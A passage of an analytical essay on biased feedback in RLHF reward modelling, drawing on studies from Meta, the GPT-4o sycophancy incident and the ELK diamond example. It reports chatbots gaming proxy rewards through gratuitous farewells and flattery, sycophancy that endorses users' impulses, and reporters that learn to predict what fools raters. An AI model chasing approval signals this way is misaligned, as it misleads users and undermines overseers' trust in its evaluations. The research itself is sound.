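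No unobserved confounding means that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of action is unrelated to the potential outcomes. If a router uses only the text of the prompt and the company logs that text, the assumption holds, because nothing unrecorded except chance can affect the choice. The assumption is much less likely to hold when users pick a model from a menu, since someone who expects difficulty may pick the stronger model for reasons that aren't in the prompt. Frauen and colleagues leave open whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to rule out confounding.

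Overlap means that every action has some chance of occurring with every kind of prompt. If the router had sent all the hard queries to the large model, the formula above would have no data for estimating the small model's accuracy on them. Literal overlap is unrealistic for text, since almost any response longer than a sentence or two appears only once in a log. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker conditions. A limited set of features, such as topic, correctness and tone, must determine how much people like a response, and every combination of those features must be possible. A reward model can then score a new response based on old ones with the same features.

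But those features often occur together. Complete answers are rarely short, for example, so few comparisons show how people trade completeness against brevity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated preferences from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and hid the scores from the reward model. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data.

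As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new comparisons from the same mix fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On comparisons where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. If the scores were normally distributed, only 14% of pairs would have such a conflict at a correlation of 0.9, compared with half at zero. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so the problem also arises outside contrived datasets.

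### When users' goals shape both the prompt and the verdict

Chatbot users write their own prompts and then judge the responses, so their goals can affect both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and are more likely to prefer technical answers. A reward model trained on their comparisons may learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised medical questions. A worried patient who asks such a question would then get an answer written for a doctor.

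The researchers tested this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two parts. In one, people asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the preference labels favour the less harmful response. Another team had already added artificial labels where they were missing, so every pair of responses was labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

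Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. In the most extreme set the rater's objective always matched the type of prompt, as in the original data, and in the mildest it matched half the time, so the two were unrelated. They trained three kinds of reward model on each set. The basic model received the rater's objective as an extra input. Another computed shared features of the text and had a separate output for each objective. The last added a penalty if a second network could guess the objective from the shared features. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons where the objective did not match the type of prompt:

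| Objective matched prompt type in training | Basic | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On comparisons where the objective did match, the basic model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% as the training data became more lopsided. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have concluded that the lopsided set was better.

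The penalty helped only when the training data contained some mismatched comparisons. Including 3,000 of them, a tenth of the training set, raised the penalised model's accuracy from 53.5% to 58.9%. This is a good reason to occasionally ask people to judge prompts they wouldn't have written.

All three models received the rater's objective, which a company seldom knows. The experiment therefore shows the effect of poor overlap when the confounder is recorded. Without a record of the objective, the developer couldn't fit separate scores.

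### Why an old reward model can fail on a new policy

RLHF also leaves some responses without feedback, even when users don't choose what gets labeled. Annotators compare responses from one policy, π₁, and reinforcement learning then produces later policies whose responses nobody has compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why more comparisons from π₁ may not help.

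Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters and L_π(θ) for its average loss on comparisons between responses from a policy π. With unlimited comparisons from π₁, training finds the θ° that minimises the loss on π₁'s responses. To train a later policy πᵢ, the developer needs the θ* that minimises the loss on πᵢ's responses. Because θ* is by definition the best choice there,

$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \geq L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

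More data from π₁ brings the estimate closer to θ°, which in general isn't the right answer, θ*. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent.

The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, which means that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. If some setting did, it would minimise the loss for every policy, and training on sufficiently varied responses from π₁ would find it. Ackermann and colleagues assume misspecification, which seems safe for any network trained to predict human preferences.

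For example, suppose people value a response of 100 words at 3 points, 200 words at 4, 300 words at 3 and 400 words at 0. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per 100 words. Policy π₁ writes responses of 100 or 200 words. People choose the longer response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead, so the reward model learns to add one point per 100 words, which is exactly right for responses of these two lengths.

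Reinforcement learning then moves the policy to responses of 300 and 400 words. The reward model still scores the longer response one point higher, although people would choose the shorter one 95% of the time. A million more comparisons from π₁ would not change this. A reward model that could fit a curve would do better, but only if the data included some responses of 300 words or more to show where the curve bends.

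In missing-data terms, the labels here are missing at random. The policy chooses a response based on the prompt, so once the text is known, whether a response has a label doesn't depend on how good it is. The damage comes from a shift in X combined with a reward model that is too simple, or from responses that had almost no chance of appearing in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise warns that accurate predictions on the original responses do not guarantee good behaviour from the optimised policy.

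A reward can stay reliable as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps of training. The researchers checked this against an answer key, using 25,600 of the policy's own answers. However, 100 steps is a short run, and it is easier to reward correct answers than good conversation.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

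Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without collecting any new labels. They use importance weighting, which gives an old comparison more influence if the new policy would be likely to produce the same pair of responses. For a prompt q, a chosen response a_w and a rejected response a_l, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid q)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid q)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid q)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid q)}$$

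If both responses are twice as likely under the new policy, the pair counts four times as much. The full ratio also includes the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer a_w, but both cancel, assuming that the mix of prompts is unchanged and that people judge the same two texts the same way whichever policy generated them.

In the example with response lengths, suppose π₁ had occasionally written responses of 300 or 400 words. As the policy moved towards long responses, the weights on the few pairs containing them would grow until the reward model penalized length. The reward model would then be wrong about short responses, but the policy would no longer be writing them.

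The procedure goes as follows:

1. Generate pairs of responses with π₁ and collect a preference on each pair.
2. Train a reward model with equal weights.
3. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that began the round.
4. Compute the probability of every old pair under π₁ and under the current policy, and from these the weights.
5. Retrain the reward model on the old pairs with the new weights.
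6. Reset the parts of the reinforcement-learning algorithm that were tuned to the old reward, and return to step 3.

The theory requires new weights after every policy update, which would be far too slow, so the researchers ran two or three long rounds instead. In one experiment, retraining increased total running time by 19%.

A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters, both labelling the training pairs and judging the final policies. The table shows how often it preferred a policy's response to a reference response:

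| Task and language model | Standard reinforcement learning | Three corrected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. The method also helped when GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging, with a win rate of 70.4% compared with 57.0%. No people judged the responses in either set-up.

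It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate single run on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and moving only the reference point of the penalty, as in step 3, won 67.5%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any correction to the reward model.

The weights in the language-model experiments were also nearly equal. The probability of a long text is a product of many small numbers, so raw weights vary enormously. Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by capping the ratio and raising it to the power 0.001. With their settings, no weight can exceed 1.0023, and a pair a trillion times less likely under the new policy still gets 0.97. The consistency proof applies to the unflattened weights. The partial versions they tested did not include retraining with equal weights,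 so some of the last four points may come from switching to a fresh reward model whose mistakes the policy hadn't yet learned to exploit.

The overlap condition holds in theory because a language model gives every possible text some probability, but a kind of response with a one-in-a-trillion chance won't appear among the 278,496 pairs in the experiments. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

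The method also requires the probability of each old response under the policy that wrote it. Developers can compute this if they generated the data themselves and kept the model. They usually can't for public datasets, responses written by people or text from a competitor's model. At Meta, annotators compared responses from a pool of models and from rewriting prompts, and a filter then removed some of the pairs, so even Meta might struggle to reconstruct the probabilities. Weighting can also correct for missing ratings, but the developer then has to estimate how likely each user was to leave one.

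Other methods adapt the reward model while the policy trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the current policy's own responses without human supervision. These methods may make better use of the old comparisons. But only new human judgements can show whether people would dislike something that appeared in none of the old responses.

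### New comparisons at Meta

Meta collected new judgements throughout the development of its character chatbots. Nie and colleagues report how accurately successive reward models predicted annotators' choices on each batch of comparisons. The rows show the latest data a reward model had trained on, and the columns show the batch used for the test:

| Trained on data up to | September 2024 | October 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
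|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month or so, a reward model went from useful to only slightly better than guessing. In a separate experiment on other data, a baseline that Meta had not trained on preferences scored 59%. The table covers comparisons based on existing conversations. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on later ones, which is about chance. If a model's own batch included comparisons it had trained on, the drop is exaggerated, but that would not change the poor results on later batches.

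Each new batch restored the reward model's accuracy without reducing it on earlier batches, and Meta had kept its instructions to annotators largely unchanged. This suggests that the conversations and responses had changed more than the annotators' tastes. If tastes had reversed, it would have been hard to fit a single reward model to all four batches.

Even the prompts depend on the policy, because a chatbot's prompt includes the conversation so far, and an earlier model wrote half of it. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a randomised test, the model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth (activity per active user) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how regularly users were active).

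*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the part of the shift due to prompts from the part due to responses. Meta's test changed the prompts, but it doesn't isolate errors in the reward model, because training on conversations like those it will face after release could help a policy even if its reward were perfect.

The failure of version 12 is weaker evidence than it first appears. Users engaged with it less although the reward model had scored it unusually highly, but the 95% confidence interval for engagement depth runs from a fall of 5.6% to a fall of 0.2%, and breadth was unchanged. Meta's 65% limit on win rates for user traffic would also have flagged two of its most successful versions. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% and raised depth by 18.2%, while version 14 had 68.1% and raised it by 11.2%. On internal traffic, version 12 had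 a win rate of only 43.7%, compared with 63.7% for version 11 and 57.3% for version 14. A disagreement between the two win rates may therefore be a better warning sign than a high win rate on user traffic, but this is based on one failure.

### Is this selection or ordinary overfitting?

Nie and colleagues describe version 12 as a case of reward-model overfitting. Overfitting ordinarily means that a model has learned accidents of its training examples. Such a reward model would do badly on fresh comparisons between the old policy's responses, and collecting more of them would help. When the logging policy is the problem, the reward model does well on those comparisons but badly on a new policy's responses, and collecting more comparisons between the old policy's responses helps little.

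Optimisation can also cause trouble even when neither problem is severe. Suppose ten responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by 1.5 points on average, because choosing the highest score selects the largest upward error. This would happen even if all ten responses came from the logging policy.

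Meta's batch results look mostly like a problem with the logging policy. Adding a batch improved accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points, while accuracy on the September batch rose by less than two points over the whole period. If the September model's problem had simply been too few examples, the later data should have improved accuracy on September's comparisons more.

Version 12 fits any of these explanations, but it would also fit if the reward model correctly predicted what annotators would prefer and users' engagement depended on something else. Meta could distinguish them by asking annotators to compare versions 11 and 12 on new user prompts. If they chose version 12 about 70% of the time, the reward model was right and annotators' preferences predicted engagement poorly. If they didn't, testing the reward model on new comparisons of older responses would show whether it had been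 unreliable all along or only on the new policy's responses.

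## When a model learns who reacts instead of which responses are good

A developer who wants to train on all the logged responses has to decide how to label the many that nobody rated. If they count as negatives, as they did in Meta's thumbs-up classifier, the model learns to predict reactions, which can be a poor guide to quality.

### Counting silence as a negative

Let R = 1 if a response received a positive reaction and R = 0 if it didn't. If users never react positively to a bad response, then

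$$P(R=1 \mid X) = P(Y=1 \mid X) \times P(R=1 \mid X, Y=1)$$

The developer wants the first factor, the chance that the response is good. The second is the chance that a user reacts to a good response of this kind. In the chatbot example, the product is 60% × 10% = 6% for chat and 80% × 1% = 0.8% for factual answers, so the model ranks chat higher even though factual answers are more often good.

If users sometimes react positively to bad responses, the reaction rate also includes P(Y=0 | X) × P(R=1 | X, Y=0), so a wrong answer that flatters the user can get a high score.

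The direction of the error depends on which reaction the developer counts. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* gives the example of users who copy good factual answers into their notes but rarely copy conversational replies, even ones they like a lot. A company that counted copies might conclude that its chatbot was good at facts and bad at conversation, while one that counted thumbs-up in the same log might conclude the opposite.

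### When the ranking is still right

The scores can be far too low and still be useful, because a developer often needs only to know which of two responses is better. Suppose response B is more likely to be good than response A. The model ranks them the wrong way round if

$$\frac{P(R=1 \mid A, Y=1)}{P(R=1 \mid B, Y=1)} > \frac{P(Y=1 \mid B)}{P(Y=1 \mid A)}$$

Factual answers are 80/60 = 1.33 times as likely to be good as chat responses, so they would still rank higher if users were up to 1.33 times as likely to react to a good chat response as to a good factual answer. Users are ten times as likely to do so, which reverses the ranking. The margin shrinks as the responses get closer in quality. If one answer has an 80% chance of being good and another has a 76% chance, a 6% difference in how readily users react is enough to reverse their ranking.

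*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data in which only positive cases carry a label. It describes two conditions under which the ranking is always right. The first is that users are equally likely to react to every good response. If they gave a thumbs-up to 5% of good responses of both types, the model would learn 3% for chat and 4% for factual answers, and dividing by 5% would recover the true 60% and 80%. This condition is weaker than labels missing completely at random, since bad responses still never get a label.

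The other condition is that users are more likely to react to a good response when responses of its kind are more often good. Both factors in the product then rise together, which preserves the order, but the developer can no longer recover the true percentages by dividing. Bekker and Davis suggest that advertising may work this way, because people are more likely to click on ads that interest them more. The chatbot example violates the condition because users react least to the kind of response that is most often good.

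In a third case, the chance that someone reacts depends only on the prompt. Reinforcement learning usually compares several responses to the same prompt, so this chance is the same for all of them and cannot change their order. For example, if people rarely react to facts, that doesn't affect how factual answers to the same question rank against each other. Problems arise when features of the response itself make people more likely to react without making the response better.

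### Training on hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's large-scale trial of a reward model that predicts "Love" reactions on its general chatbot, Meta AI. Users give this reaction by pressing and holding a message and choosing a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. Hearts are most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

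The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users stayed. A ten-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for first-day chatbot use, but it compared different people. Someone who enjoys chatbots may both give hearts and come back, regardless of the quality of particular responses.

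The team trained the reward model on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They raised the share of hearts to 10%, a hundred times the natural rate, to give the model enough positive examples. If the messages without hearts were a random sample, this change multiplies every message's odds of a heart by about 111, which inflates the predicted probabilities but keeps their order.

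The model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Users seldom send a heart after a refusal, even a valid one, so nearly all good refusals enter the data as negatives. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly. The team left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same for all three. For each prompt, they generated four responses and trained the chatbot on the one with the highest score. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

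| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37%, and the interval for the milder version runs from 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may write many. After a correction, the interval for the larger effect would almost certainly still exclude zero, but the interval for the smaller one might not.

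The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations for no reason. It would respond to gibberish with a farewell, then say goodbye again after the next message. The paper gives "Bye! Sending Love!" as an example. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, presumably because satisfied users send hearts as they leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

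The farewells are the most visible symptom, but they can explain only a little of the increase. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points. If each was still twice as likely as average to receive a heart, the extra farewells would have raised the total number of hearts by about 2%. Most of the other 26 points probably came from a change of tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new responses as more positive, and the team noticed more cheerfulness and exclamation marks. The length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

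A warmer tone may be a real improvement for someone who wants company. The number of hearts can't show whether it is, because it would rise by 28% if good responses became 28% more common or if users became 28% more likely to react to the same good responses. If more than 78% of the baseline's responses were already good, even a perfect chatbot could not have received 28% more hearts through quality alone.

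### What a correlation of 0.95 validates

Before training on the heart model, the team tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had optimised for hearts. They calculated each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when users tried that version, finding a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use the score to block releases that would reduce satisfaction as measured by hearts.

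This is strong evidence that the model predicts hearts, but not that it recognises good responses, because both sides of the comparison measure reactions. Suppose the ten versions were equally accurate and differed only in cheerfulness. If users send more hearts to cheerful chatbots, and the model has learned this, the correlation could still be 0.95. Testing for quality would require comparing the scores with some other measure, such as expert reviews of the same versions.

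The paper contains some evidence of that kind. As the weight on hearts increased, the score from a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness fell from 1.53 to 1.28. That score is only a prediction, however, and a model optimised for an additional goal has less room to improve on the others. The team also found that helpfulness and predicted hearts were generally positively correlated. More direct evidence is that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues therefore considered it useful mainly for tone and style, and they recommend combining it with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They also state that hearts are a proxy for satisfaction.

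Accuracy on individual messages has the same limitation. On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model had an AUROC of 0.85. This is the probability that it scores a random message with a heart above a random message without one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the worked example, a model that scored responses only by type, with chat always above factual, would have an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting thumbs-up. Its AUROC for predicting which responses are good would be 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

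The team ran one test of whether single-response labels can teach a model to rank responses. They took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on full pairs, which suggests that losing the pairs does little harm. But the annotators had judged every response, so a 0 meant that someone had rejected it, whereas in the heart data a 0 usually means that nobody reacted.

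### Predicting survival from the time of a blood test

In medicine, a model can predict outcomes accurately from the process that created the data. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year to see whether each of 272 common laboratory tests could predict if a patient would be alive three years later. They separated the result of a test, which reflects the patient's body, from facts about how the test was ordered, which reflect what doctors were doing.

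Whether a doctor had ordered a test at all was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were less likely to die, often because the test was part of a routine check-up.

The researchers could then compare how well results and timing predicted survival for 210 tests. Timing meant the hour and day of the order and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. For 36 tests, neither improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the remaining 174 (68%).

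White blood cell counts show how this happens. Among patients tested at 4 am, 85.4% of those with a normal result were alive three years later. Among those tested at 4 pm, the figure was 93.0% for abnormally low results and 91.4% for abnormally high ones. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the time of the order gives information about the patient beyond the test result.

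This is useful for a hospital that only wants to identify patients at risk. Including both results and timing gave the best predictions for 127 of the 210 tests, and Agniel and colleagues object to treating the process as noise. They also warn that such a model might work only at the two hospitals they studied, and that hospitals would need to update it as their procedures changed. They did not test this, but the model could fail if, for example, a hospital started drawing everyone's blood at 4 am so that results were ready for the morning round. The hour would then no longer show that a doctor was worried.

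A model that predicts heart reactions is vulnerable to the same kind of change. If Meta replaced the long press with a visible button, different people would react to different messages, and the old model would be out of date even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

Training a chatbot on the predictions causes a more serious problem, because the training deliberately changes the process. Agniel and colleagues note that no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chances. Moving a test to the afternoon would raise the patient's predicted chances without helping the patient. Similarly, in Meta's data, a farewell was a sign that a conversation had gone well. Reinforcement learning raised the score partly by producing more farewells, including in conversations that had not gone well.

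### Four biases in thumbs-up data

The developers of Meta's character chatbots came to distrust user signals for similar reasons. In a small study, predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat broadly matched their main reward model on which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, and they list four biases, all of which can be traced to ordinary user habits. They give no measurements, so it's hard to say how large each bias is.

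People tend not to rate anything until they have what they wanted. They skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, even if the question made that answer possible. A model trained on these reactions favours long answers over clarifying questions. People's habit of rating late may also explain why the versions trained on hearts asked fewer follow-up questions.

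People also use a thumbs-up as a polite way to end a conversation. The last messages often contain thanks, good wishes and flattery, so the model learns to reward those. Nie and colleagues call this "ending bias" and link it to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

Reactions also depend on what people are doing. For example, the ratio of positive to negative labels differed greatly between romantic role-play and making images. A model can reduce its error by recognising the activity without judging the response, as in the worked example.

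Finally, people who are already in a good mood may give a thumbs-up for the conversation as a whole, but the log attaches it to one message. The models gave too much weight to signs of satisfaction in earlier turns and too little to the response they were supposed to score.

The first two biases are more dangerous for reinforcement learning, because a chatbot can exploit them in its next response by answering immediately instead of asking a question, or by adding a compliment. The activity and the user's earlier mood are the same for every candidate response to a prompt, so they shouldn't change the ranking. They still do harm, because a reward model that can predict most reactions from the context may learn little about the response. Over a longer conversation, a chatbot can also influence the user's mood.

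These biases and the failure of version 12 explain why the team used the two signals only to help select training examples.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

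The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the ratings may have caused much of the problem or only a little.

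The tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users over the experts, which it later called the wrong decision. Its measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. To the extent that it relied on the thumbs ratings, it was testing the model with the same signal it had used for training, so behavior that training had rewarded was likely to do well in the trial too.

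### Unrepresentative raters or a real preference for agreement?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might reward sycophancy for two reasons. First, the people who click may be unusual, or flattery may prompt clicks from people who otherwise wouldn't have rated the answer. In that case, most users don't like flattering answers any better, and the problem would disappear if everyone rated every answer. Second, most users may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. The ratings would then accurately reflect what users like, and collecting more of them wouldn't help a company that wants its model to be honest.

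Volunteered ratings alone can't show whether responses got more thumbs-up because they were better or because of who chose to rate them. For example, *Who's in Charge?* found a high share of thumbs-up in conversations where users seemed to have picked up false beliefs, and either explanation could account for it.

Experiments that ask every participant for a rating avoid this problem, and they mostly suggest that people do prefer sycophantic responses. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

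In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

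In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one made it mildly sycophantic, one made it strongly sycophantic, and one left its default behavior unchanged. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version finished with 81.9% of answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. Without such pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

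They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26), and lower than all the others for respect. People also became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% for the default, though this result was less certain statistically. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's help, and the finished emails were about equally good for all four versions.

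Neither sycophantic version received significantly better ratings than the default. If this also held for GPT-4o, a general preference for agreement would explain why training on thumbs ratings makes a model less candid, but not why it would make a model more agreeable than usual. Selection among raters could explain the increase, since an effusive answer may draw more clicks without satisfying more people. However, the default model was already quite sycophantic and its ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little room for an improvement to show. It was also a newer model than GPT-4o.

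Unrepresentative raters can't be the whole reason thumbs ratings favour agreement, because the experiments found a preference for agreeable responses, or at least for an agreeable manner, in people who had no choice about whether to rate. How much selection adds to this effect among ChatGPT's users is unknown.

A company could find out by randomly giving users a candid or an agreeable version and asking a random sample in each group whether the answer satisfied them. Suppose 54% of volunteered ratings are positive for the candid version and 70% for the agreeable one. Here are two situations that would produce those figures, each with 100,000 answers per version. In both, dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down 2% of the time.

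| | Users satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid version | 70% | 1% | 700 | 600 | 54% |
| Agreeable version, if it only draws more clicks | 70% | 2% | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |
| Agreeable version, if users prefer it | 82% | 1% | 820 | 360 | about 70% |

In the first situation, 70% of the sampled users would report being satisfied with each version. In the second, 70% would be satisfied with one version and 82% with the other. About 200 answers per group would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size. Almost everyone in the sample would have to reply, or the survey would have its own selection problem. The sample would also need to be small, because *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that asking for feedback too often annoys users.

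Researchers could also use behaviour that software can record for everyone. Chang and colleagues tracked the mouse movements and gaze of paid workers who had to judge every answer before they could continue. Predictions from the text alone matched the workers' choices 55% of the time, and adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Companies could record mouse movements from users who never rate an answer. That accuracy is too low for judging single answers, but the method might show whether users who don't rate answers differ on average from those who do, if mouse movements relate to preferences in the same way for both groups.

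Even if people do prefer the agreeable version, Naveed and Fain could not tell whether they disliked the accurate version because it disagreed with them or because of how it expressed disagreement. Testing four versions that combine agreement or disagreement with a warm or neutral tone would distinguish these explanations. If tone matters most, a company could make its model more popular without making it less honest.

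The timing of the rating also matters, because people rate advice before they know how it turned out. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. The users had often accepted the drafts enthusiastically, but many quickly regretted sending the messages. A company could ask the same users for a second rating a week later to see whether approval of agreeable answers fades faster than approval of candid ones.

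## When a model learns what the reviewer believes

Even if a company pays people to rate every response, so that no labels are missing, the ratings can mislead if raters see only part of what they are judging. A programmer with ten minutes may approve a long program after trying two inputs, and a user may approve a chatbot's summary of web pages the user hasn't opened.

### Two models with the same loss

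Let J = 1 if the rater judges a response to be good, and let Y = 1 if it really is good. With enough data, a reward model trained on the judgements approaches P(J = 1 | X), but the developer wants P(Y = 1 | X). The two are equal for any kind of case on which raters make no mistakes.

Suppose the company trains on 10,000 short programs, simple enough for raters to catch every bug. One possible model predicts whether a program works, and another predicts whether a rater would approve it. Raters approve exactly the programs that work, so if each model gives the correct outcome a probability of 99%, both have an average loss of 0.010. The company then scores long programs, 30% of which contain bugs that no rater would notice. The two models make different predictions about those programs, and the company can't tell from the 10,000 labels which model it has trained.

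Predictable mistakes by raters make the problem worse. Suppose raters always miss one kind of bug, which appears in 100 of the 10,000 programs. The model that predicts the truth now has an average loss of 0.056, while the one that predicts approval stays at 0.010, so training favours the wrong model. Random mistakes wouldn't have this effect, because neither model could predict them.

A developer can keep the labels accurate by dropping the cases that raters find hard. But those cases then have no chance of being labeled, so overlap fails for exactly the cases where the two models differ.

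### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argues that this problem could become dangerous as AI systems improve. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes a camera's recording so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions that lead to videos they like. Some actions might produce a reassuring video only because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

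The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases where people can tell what happened. Two kinds of reporter would answer all the training questions correctly. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's internal representation of the room, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person.

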